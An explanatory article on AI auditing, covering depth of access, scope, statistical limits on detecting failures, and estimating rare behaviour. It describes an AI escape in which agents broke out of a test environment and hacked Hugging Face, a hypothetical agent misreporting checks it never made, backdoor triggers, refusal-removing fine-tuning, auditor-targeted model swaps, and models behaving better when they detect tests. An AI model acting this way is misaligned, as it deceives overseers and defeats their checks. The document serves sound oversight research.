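# How Access and the Choice of What to Examine Determine What an AI Audit Can Find

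## What an AI audit examines and what it can miss

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against stated claims or standards, ending in a reported conclusion. The auditee is the company or body whose system or practices the auditor examines, and the scope is the set of systems, time periods and questions the audit covers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives the examples of assessing whether a system discriminates, deceives its users or flatters them. It also cites recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as signs of momentum towards compulsory audits and related assessments.

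SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed under an accord with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails.

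Older industries use the word "audit" more strictly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes three conditions behind aerospace certification: the auditors are independent outsiders, they follow a traceable process under a standard, and they test at the level of the fault. A fault in the whole system therefore calls for a test of the whole system. The paper also reviews 58 documents, published up to 2024, on AI audits that look beyond the model. Fewer than half used the term "auditor" directly, and about two thirds proposed a method, while the rest applied an existing one.

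Writers on AI also differ over how much help an audit requires from the auditee. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes a narrow conception, in which auditors study a system's behaviour without the provider's approval, from a broad one, in which they also examine documentation, logs and data management and so need the provider's cooperation. The EU's AI Act mandates the broad conception. The definition given at the start covers both, as well as an examination by the company's own staff, which the aerospace conditions would rule out.

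### Benchmarks, red teams and company reports

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually scored automatically. An evaluator might give a model 500 questions on contract law and report that it answered 84 per cent correctly. At best, that figure measures performance on those questions under those conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that models can score highly without solving the task, for instance by finding solution files left in the test environment. Benchmarks are still a sensible choice for an organisation short of time, expertise or resources. However, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation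 objective.

In a red-team exercise, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They may try to talk a chatbot out of its refusals, or chain several small flaws into a serious one. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none does, because the result depends on the attackers' skill and how long they had.

Auditors can use both as evidence, but they must also judge that evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests, which produce observations, from audits, which must judge whether the evidence is adequate for the stated objective and make the limits of that judgement explicit. The paper gives the example of an image classifier whose developer claims that it keeps a stated minimum accuracy when images contain a stated amount of random noise. A tester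 adds the noise and measures the accuracy. An auditor considers that result alongside logs, documentation and development records, and decides whether the claim holds for the system being audited. Good results with noise would not support a claim about fog or changed lighting, and the auditor should say so in the report.

A company's own safety report differs from an external audit mainly in who vouches for it. The report is usually a system card, which describes the properties and risks of a new model or system. Its writers may know a great deal that outsiders do not, but they work for a company that wants to release the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a deadline. Outside assessors may have no conflict of interest, but they often lack the access to judge the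 risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore want frontier audits (audits of the most capable systems and their developers) to combine independence with deep access to non-public information.

They distinguish two activities within such an audit. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a company reports having used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation. Usage varies across the field. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), for example, groups outside evaluation, auditing and verification under "third-party assessment". A reader therefore can't tell from the term alone what the assessors did.

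### The parts of an AI system

People speak of auditing "an AI", but a working product has several parts, and a fault can sit in any of them.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights, so examiners either run the model and observe its outputs or analyse the intermediate values it computes. A developer also rarely has just one set of weights. Brundage and colleagues list saved versions from different points in training, variants for particular customers, previews for partners and internal research models.

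The same weights can behave differently under different serving software, which loads the weights onto computers and produces the answers. The International Network's guidance attributes such differences to bugs in the software, errors in the template that formats a conversation for the model, and quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing. The differences may barely show in average scores. The guidance advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large gap.

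The configuration is everything set around a model in use. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives along with the user's request), tools, memory, monitoring, filters on inputs and outputs, and rules that route requests among several models. Companies change these often, and a small change can matter a good deal. Brundage and colleagues mention enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter's threshold, or altering the routing for some users or at certain times of day. Strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities at low risk, while a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm once it is part of a larger system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) uses the term "operational audit" for examining what surrounds the model, such as data pipelines, logging and service reliability.

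An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code, so that it can take actions as well as give answers. Other software, often called a scaffold, passes the results of each action back to the model and manages what it can use next. An auditor can examine what the tools permit the agent to do and what the agent did on a given occasion. To examine what it did, the auditor needs the trace, which is a record of the messages, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results from one run.

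An audit can also examine the company itself. Its training logs, accounts of computing use, internal test results, incident reports, board minutes and the emails in which managers approved a release can establish who decided what, and on what evidence. Auditors can also examine computing hardware, since a large block of unexplained computing time may point to an unannounced training run. Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none at all: "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

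Attention to these parts has been very uneven. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and others in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent the full system. They also found researchers who confused the two. One team auditing AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, reported figures such as sensitivity. Sensitivity is a property of the model, the share of true cases it flags, but a clinic's results would also depend on how staff take the photographs and what a doctor does with the model's answer.

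### Two separate questions

An auditor can find a fault only if it affects the material the auditor sees. That material depends on two choices. The first is the depth of access, which ranges from a system's outputs alone, through the model's internals, to the company's records and staff. The second is the unit of analysis, or what the audit examines, which can be a model, a deployed system, an agent or a company. These choices are separate, so a "deep" audit is not necessarily comprehensive, as an investigation from the summer of 2026 shows.

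In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents had behaved. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

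The investigators studied the agents' reasoning and collaboration during the attack, which no ordinary customer could have done, but the scope of their investigation was narrow. According to Redwood Research, the agreement covered agent behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the Hugging Face attack, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. That scope left out agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July, both of which OpenAI has since described.

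Deeper access does not make up for a narrow scope, or a wider scope for poor access. If OpenAI had let the investigators query the main model as much as they liked, the message boards in May would still have been out of scope. If it had extended the scope back to May but handed over only written summaries, they would have covered more of the company's activity but seen all of it less clearly. The investigators stated their limits openly, but a reader who knew only that outsiders had gone into OpenAI's offices could easily assume they had reached a verdict on the company.

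### A purchasing agent with five faults

An invented case makes it easier to compare audits, because its faults are known from the start. Suppose a company trains a language model, builds a purchasing agent on it, and sells the agent to manufacturers. When a customer asks for 5,000 steel brackets by March, the agent searches a supplier database, emails for quotations, checks certificates and insurance, ranks the bids, and places the order once a manager approves. The company tells its customers that the agent treats suppliers even-handedly, that a safety filter screens every order for signs of fraud, and that the agent has carried out every check listed in its reports.

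The company and its product have five faults:

1. The outputs treat two groups of suppliers differently. When price, quality and delivery record are equal, the agent ranks suppliers from one region below suppliers from another.
2. The model misbehaves only on a rare trigger. If a bid contains one particular odd phrase, the model recommends that bidder whatever the price. Without the phrase it behaves normally.
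3. The safety filter is off in the live product. An engineer disabled it after customers complained of delays. It still runs in the copy that the company uses for testing.
4. The agent reports checks that it never made. Some of its reports state that it confirmed a supplier's insurance, although it never opened the insurer's register or contacted anyone.
5. A riskier model is in use only inside the company. It is more capable than the one on sale and has fewer safeguards, and engineers let it write code and operate internal systems. No customer has ever had access to it.

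The faults are independent, so repairing one leaves the other four in place. They also belong to different parts of the business. The rare trigger is in the weights, the missing filter is a configuration fault, and the checks are missed during particular runs. The internal model, which is not part of the purchasing agent, has a close parallel in the Hugging Face case, though it may look like the most contrived item on the list. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that primarily drove the incident was an internal-only research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

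## Kinds of access: outputs, internals and company records

Software testers call a test "black-box" if they can run the program but not see inside it, and "white-box" if they can see everything. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to AI audits. It uses "grey-box" for the cases in between and adds its own term, "outside-the-box", for access to material around the system, such as training data, code and internal test results.

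At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of proprietary models had received black-box access and a little documentation. Some companies had lobbied to limit what auditors could see. In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act, that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They base their own argument on the tests that each kind of access makes possible.

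### Black-box access

An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs. This is enough to run a fixed test set, try attacks by hand, or have a program generate and vary thousands of inputs. For example, the auditor could check the purchasing agent for regional bias by submitting pairs of bids that differ only in the supplier's region and counting how often the agent favors each region.

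Auditors can also use the internals of an open model, which anyone can download, to develop an attack, and then try the same attack on a closed model. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way.

The main difficulty is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The auditor has to guess which ones matter, so the results partly reflect those guesses. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system is free of failures. Black-box access also prevents the auditor from seeing which part of a system produced a result. If the purchasing agent declines a fraudulent order, the auditor can't tell whether the model recognised the fraud or the filter blocked it. Asking the model doesn't help much, because language models often give inaccurate accounts of how they reached their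 decisions.

### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, most commonly token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. An ordinary user sees only the token the system picks, while an auditor with the probabilities can also see how likely the alternatives were.

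Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose an agent must answer "A" or "B" to say which of two suppliers it prefers. An auditor who sees only outputs has to ask the same question many times to estimate how often the agent picks A. If it picks A in 60 of 100 attempts, the estimate still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The token probabilities give the figure in a single query. They help less with long answers, where many different wordings can express the same decision.

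Token probabilities also help an auditor search for prompts that produce a forbidden answer. The auditor can change a word in a prompt, check whether the forbidden answer has become more likely, keep the change if it has, and try again. An auditor who sees only the outputs may be unable to tell a prompt that nearly worked from one that was not close.

Other forms of grey-box access include access to embeddings (the numbers a model converts its input into) and selected activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Casper and colleagues stress that grey-box access comes in many degrees, so readers can learn little from the label alone about what an auditor had.

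### White-box access

With white-box access, the auditor can inspect all the weights, activations and gradients, and can train the model further. A gradient shows how a small change in each of many numbers would raise or lower a chosen quantity, such as the probability that the agent approves a fraudulent bid. The auditor computes the gradient, adjusts the numbers to move that quantity in the desired direction, and repeats until the model fails or the search stops making progress.

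This works best on images, because a pixel can be made very slightly brighter. Since words can't be adjusted gradually, attacks on language models often use the gradient to pick promising substitutions and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of, which is one reason to run such a search even on a product that the public will only use as a black box.

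Auditors can also alter the activations directly instead of changing the input, which researchers call a latent-space attack. This makes some failures easier to find, including backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, like the purchasing agent's response to one odd phrase.

Auditors can learn from reading activations as well as from changing them. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With only outputs, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With the activations, the auditor can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model may not represent the user's politics at all. That failure is better evidence against pandering than a large set of innocuous conversations, but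 it isn't proof, since a better probe might succeed.

Auditors can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, to test for abilities that it has but doesn't normally show. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this can leave the dangerous knowledge in place. Several research groups have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this refusal training. Fine-tuning can thus show auditors what the model might do if someone stole its weights or if the company let customers fine-tune it.

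A company can allow all these techniques without handing over the weights by letting auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. They class it as very light grey-box access, although they say it permits every white-box technique except copying the model.

### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data and settings, details of deployment, and the company's own test results. It is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access, because an auditor may have the complete weights without having seen the training data, or have many company documents without being able to query the model.

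Such material helps auditors decide what to test. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow section of society, the auditor has a reason to look for particular biases. Internal test results show which areas the company has already covered. Existing code also saves time, since finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks or months.

Sometimes the records contain the problem itself. Casper and colleagues cite two examinations of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content others had overlooked. Training data may also contain examples planted to create a backdoor. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. For the purchasing agent, an auditor could search the training data for bids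 that contain unusual phrases and always received a favourable recommendation.

Brundage and colleagues list 37 types of access, and only seven of them involve the system itself, such as querying it, fine-tuning it or inspecting its weights. The others include signed statements by managers, interviews, attendance at meetings, casual conversations with employees, and "walkthroughs", in which the auditor follows a company process from start to finish. These sources differ in how much they prove. A manager's signed statement that a filter is running shows that the manager is prepared to vouch for it, while a system log may show whether the filter ran.

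### Later versions of the scheme

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it. They keep the three colours for access to the model but grade time and information separately, with information ranging from minimal to comprehensive. A company at the low end of the information scale might give evaluators a list of its safety measures, and one at the high end might let them work directly with its filters.

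They then combine the three scales into access levels:

- **AL1:** black-box access, minimal information and at least 20 business days.
- **AL2:** grey-box access, substantial information and at least 20 business days.
- **AL3:** white-box access, comprehensive information and more than 20 business days.

These levels describe how much access evaluators receive. They are easy to confuse with the "AI Assurance Levels" of Brundage and colleagues, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for today's leading companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

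A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, adopted the three levels in May 2026. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support. The report sorts access by what the evaluator touches, such as outputs, settings, data or computing infrastructure. It also distinguishes reading a model's internals from changing them, which the colours do not.

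The EU's AI Act mentions only access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, a draft of the implementing rules specified this as access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and the state of the system, along with every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Defining access by what employees have avoids labels such as "black-box" and "white-box", and regulators can check whether the standard is met if they can find out what employees are able to see.

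### Two meanings of "grey-box"

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use "grey-box" differently in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong. Their grey-box investigator has the deployment logs, the prompts, the documents the system could consult and the record of its tool calls, but no access to the model's internals. This is typically the position of a business that has built a product on another company's model. Casper and colleagues would class the investigator's material as outside-the-box.

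They illustrate their scheme with an invented incident, in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

- The firm has grey-box access. It finds that a suspect entry in the assistant's document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the policy checks ran as configured. It can't look inside the model.
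- The model's provider has white-box access and links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data.
- A regulator has black-box access. It can show that the assistant behaved harmfully again and again, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs.

Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, uses "grey-box" similarly. The model remains a black box, but the evaluator also knows the business around it, such as its rules, users and known risks. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* instead links the colours to who the auditor is, and associates grey-box access with trusted third parties who review documentation and run tests under controlled conditions.

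Two firms could therefore each sell a "grey-box audit" of the purchasing agent and do quite different work. An auditor with token probabilities and a few activations could measure how strongly the model favours suppliers from one region, but would have no record of what the agent did for real customers. An auditor with the logs and settings could compare the agent's reports with its tool calls and find that it never opened the insurer's register. This auditor could also see that the filter is off in the live product, but could study the model's preferences only through its outputs. The first audit, however well done, would not help a buyer who wanted to know about missed insurance checks.

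Here, "grey-box" keeps its older meaning of partial access to the model's internals, and logs and prompts count as outside-the-box.

### Hard cases

Even writers who start from the same scheme disagree about where some kinds of access belong.

| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, or the raw scores behind them | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
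| Full reasoning text | Not placed | Black-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples | White-box | Grey-box | Not placed | Grey-box |
| Full training data | Outside-the-box | Separate scale for information | White-box | White-box |

**Visible reasoning text.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company may show users a summary of it or nothing. Access to the full text seems better described as "black-box", because the auditor is still reading words the model produced and can't see the computation behind them, though some writers understandably treat the text as a glimpse of the internals. Whether the auditor read the full text or a summary also matters, and neither "black-box" nor "white-box" conveys that.

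With a fine-tuning interface, the auditor uploads examples, the company's computers adjust the model's weights, and the auditor queries the altered model. The auditor has changed the internals without seeing them. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but note that OpenAI already offered it for GPT-3.5 through an interface. Hurel and colleagues' distinction between reading internals and changing them fits this case much better. Charnock and colleagues treat fine-tuning as grey-box if the auditor supplies only the examples, and as white-box if the auditor can also write the loss function, the formula that scores the model during training and so determines what it learns.

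Companies can provide a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want it because a refusal conceals whether the model could have done the task. Charnock and colleagues rightly class this as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only outputs. Testing this model shows what it can do, but evaluators also need to test the ordinary version to learn how often customers could get it to do those things.

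**A filter that can be switched off.** Switching a filter off is also black-box access, because the auditor changes a setting and reads the outputs. But it overcomes one limitation of black-box testing, since an auditor of the purchasing agent could send the same fraudulent orders with the filter on and then off to separate what the filter blocks from what the model itself declines. Charnock and colleagues class access to a filter as grey-box if evaluators can see its result for each message, and as white-box if they can inspect and test the filter on its own. Hurel and colleagues put changing safety controls in the same category as changing the model's weights.

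The last two cases suggest that a company can make a black-box audit considerably more informative without revealing anything about the model's internals.

### What depth leaves out

Two auditors with the same depth of access can have very different chances of finding a fault if one can make many more queries than the other. If a failure occurs at random once in every 1,000 attempts, an auditor with 100 queries has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat the number of queries as a resource separate from access and computing power.

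Computing power matters most to auditors with deep access, because permission to analyse a model's activations is of little use to a group that can't afford the machines to do it. *AI Integrity* notes that comprehensive audits are expensive for models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. In their experiments, Goyal and colleagues use "compute" more narrowly, to mean the size of the small neural network that the auditor trains to analyse the evidence.

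Evaluators also need time to read documents and run tests, and time is often even scarcer. Outside evaluators had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, while the EU's code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong.

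Auditors also need some freedom to choose their tests. A developer that knows the questions in advance can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria and to change the scope as issues emerge. Goyal and colleagues suggest that future studies could also vary whether auditors may choose each query based on earlier answers.

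The Hugging Face investigators had little of this freedom, because they had agreed their questions with OpenAI beforehand. The period they examined was also fixed, though accounts of its dates differ. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July.

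Charnock and colleagues doubt that an auditor who lacks one of these things can make up for it with more of another. They argue that a backdoor remains very hard to find from outputs, even for evaluators who have the entire training dataset. But they allow that deeper access could partly compensate for a short evaluation, since token probabilities reduce the number of samples that evaluators need. Goyal and colleagues tested such substitutions directly and found that they worked much better for some audit tasks than for others.

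## When a failure can be detected at all

A failure is detectable at a given level of access if what the auditor observes would differ, with a high enough probability to be useful, if the failure were absent. Statistics makes this definition exact and sets a limit on how well any possible test can detect the failure.

### The limit on any test

An auditor's observations are partly random, because an AI system may give different answers to the same question and auditors often pick test cases at random. A failure changes how likely each observation is. Let P be the probability distribution of the observations if the failure is present, and Q the distribution if it is absent.

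Any test amounts to a rule that certain observations count as signs of the failure. Call that set of observations A. If the failure is present, the test detects it with probability P(A). If the failure is absent, the test raises a false alarm with probability Q(A). The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) that any choice of A can produce. So for every test:

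detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

When the total variation distance TV(P, Q) is 0, P and Q are identical and the observations provide no evidence about whether the failure is present. When it is 1, some test is always right. At 0.05, an auditor who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm has at most a 10 per cent chance of detecting a real failure. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) uses the same limit in another form, in which the chance of missing a real failure plus the chance of a false alarm is at least 1 − TV(P, Q).

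More observations can help, but only by a limited amount. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives the simplest bound, that the distance for several independent observations is at most the sum of their separate distances. For n observations of the same kind, this is n times the distance for one. If a single query has a distance of 0.001, then 100 queries have a distance of at most 0.1. If a single query has a distance of 0, repeating it will not help.

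The true distance can be far below this bound. According to *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026), the distances for single observations don't in general determine the distance for many, even approximately. Two faults that are equally hard to detect with one query can therefore take very different numbers of queries to detect.

### Regional bias in numbers

Goyal and colleagues measure bias in a classifier as the gap between its average predictions for two groups. For the purchasing agent, the auditor can use the paired bids described earlier, which differ only in the supplier's region. If a fair agent would pick each region half the time and this one picks the favoured region 55 per cent of the time, the distance between the two agents for one pair is 0.05.

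The n-times bound would allow a perfect test after 20 pairs, but the distance for 20 pairs is only about 0.18, because a fair agent will often pick the same region 11 or more times out of 20 by luck. The auditor needs about 1,080 pairs to bring both error rates down to 5 per cent, and would need about 27,000 if the agent picked the favoured region only 51 per cent of the time. As a rule, halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed.

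The pairs must also differ from one another. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which treats an audit as a statistical test under a fixed kind of access, counts repeated answers about one test item as a single observation. Counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. An auditor who put the same two bids to the agent 1,080 times would learn a lot about how the agent handles those bids but little about how it treats suppliers in general.

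*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers how to detect a service that secretly sends a fraction e of its requests to a different model. It proves that even the best test needs on the order of 1/e² queries if the genuine model could also have given the substitute's answers.

But the auditor can share this work with the company. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure for checking a company's claim about an average. If g is the smallest error that matters, the company runs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor runs only about 1/g. When g is 0.05, that means 400 evaluations for the company and 20 for the auditor, before constant factors. The auditor must also be able to run the program that generates the test cases, so access to outputs alone is not enough.

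### Rare failures and the 3/n rule

Suppose that the agent sometimes, at random, orders ten times the quantity the customer asked for, and that a sound agent never does so. If this happened in 5 per cent of orders, the distance for one order would be 0.05, the same as for a pair of bids in the regional example. Yet the auditor would need only 59 orders for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen, because a single wrong order proves the fault, unlike a single preference for one region.

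Failures that reach the market are usually much rarer than that, and an auditor may well see none. If the agent fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

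After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. If 5 million people each made one request a day, a product that failed once in 1,000 requests would fail 5,000 times a day. To support a claim of at most one failure a day on average, the auditor would need about 15 million clean trials.

The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* distinguishes having a sample large enough to contain the misbehaviour from having a check sensitive enough to detect it. If the auditor's check catches only half of the wrong orders, the bound doubles to 6/n.

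Developers can run far more trials than most outsiders, but they can still miss very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases. They don't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and they warn that a million-sample run is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the formula above, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once would be about one in ten.

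A trigger phrase is worse than a random fault of the same average frequency. The 3/n rule covers only the kind of trial the auditor ran. If the phrase is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities, and a million ordinary bids will almost certainly not include it. P and Q are therefore practically the same to an auditor who tests only ordinary bids. In live use, however, a supplier who knows the phrase can put it in every bid, so the average failure rate gives the customer little reassurance.

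### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

Since 2025, researchers have looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures, either by adding assumptions or by using more than a yes-or-no result from each trial. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had already shown on small models that methods using the models' internals could beat random sampling.

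A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still comply occasionally. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of the bad behaviour for each of several hundred queries, often from the model's token probabilities, and take the ten highest values. After a suitable transformation, these values tend to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of how likely the bad behaviour is on the worst query in a much larger set.

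In one study, forecasts of the risk among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of misuse cases. That is impressive for a sample one hundredth of the size, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision. The method assumes that live queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the extreme values continue along the same line beyond the sample. The paper acknowledges that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

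Whether an audit detects a failure also depends on how many times the auditor tries each query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

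To avoid so much sampling, they alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They can then estimate harm rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With no other information, 500 samples without a harmful answer give an upper bound of one in 167 under the 3/n rule. The method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies only to one exact request, because even an innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

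In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's outputs to study answers that are far too long or repetitive. They generate prompts at random, keep those with the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, behaviour that appears only after four rounds has a probability of about one in 10,000. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations. The probability refers to their artificial prompts, and they caution against taking it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in live use.

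None of this helps much with the trigger phrase. Bids without the phrase produce normal behaviour, so extrapolating from their extreme values doesn't predict what happens when the phrase appears. Eshra and colleagues' method needs answers that get gradually worse, and a phrase that works completely or not at all doesn't produce them.

### Why deeper access cannot hurt

Suppose one auditor has a model's outputs, and another has its weights and the software that runs them. The second auditor can run the model on the first auditor's inputs, obtain outputs with the same probabilities, and apply the first auditor's test. So the best test using the weights is at least as good as the best test using the outputs. Access to token probabilities falls in between, because an auditor can compute them from the weights and generate outputs from them. More generally, applying the same computation to samples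 from two distributions never increases the total variation distance between them.

This argument compares the best possible tests, which auditors may not find. An auditor with millions of activations may choose a bad way to analyse them, or lack the computing power to do it properly. The argument also assumes that both auditors examine the same object.

An auditor with the purchasing agent's weights can't tell whether the safety filter is disabled in the live product, because the weights are the same either way. The distance between the weights in the two cases is exactly 0, and more computing power won't change that. An auditor with only a customer account could send the live product some fraudulent orders and see whether they go through, but can't work out the weights from the answers and so can't search the weights for signs of the trigger phrase.

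Neither auditor can compute what the other sees, so neither has "more" access in the sense the argument requires. White-box access to a system ranks above black-box access to the same system, but white-box access to a model doesn't rank above black-box access to the product built on it. An auditor with both views can do at least as well as an auditor with only one, because the first auditor can ignore the extra view.

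### Special treatment for the auditor

All the calculations so far assume that the system treats the auditor as it treats everyone else. A company can deliberately break that assumption. Goyal and colleagues use the term "fairwashing" for manipulating the audit evidence so that an unfair system appears fair.

If the company can recognise the auditor's queries, it can answer them with a fair model and answer everyone else with the biased one. The auditor then observes Q whether or not the product is biased, so the distance is 0. Three thousand clean trials would bound only the failure rate of the fair model, which customers don't use.

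A company can recognise an auditor by the account or the questions. *KBF* (2026) notes that some tools for checking which model a service runs use a fixed set of queries, which a dishonest provider could spot and forward to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends queries that look like ordinary traffic. It also allows for a provider that substitutes another model only some of the time, which makes the substitution harder to detect.

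Deeper access can help an auditor detect false answers, since they may not match the model's internals. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, deeper access did more than extra queries to expose substituted answers. But it can't help if the company hands over the weights of a different model, so the auditor also has to check that the audited version is the one in use.

**Models that recognise tests.** A model can cause the same problem even if the company is honest. If it can tell a test from real use, it may behave better in the test, and the auditor's results will not carry over to real use. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or evaluation. The model labelled almost 100 per cent of examples from traditional tests as evaluations, including tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations.

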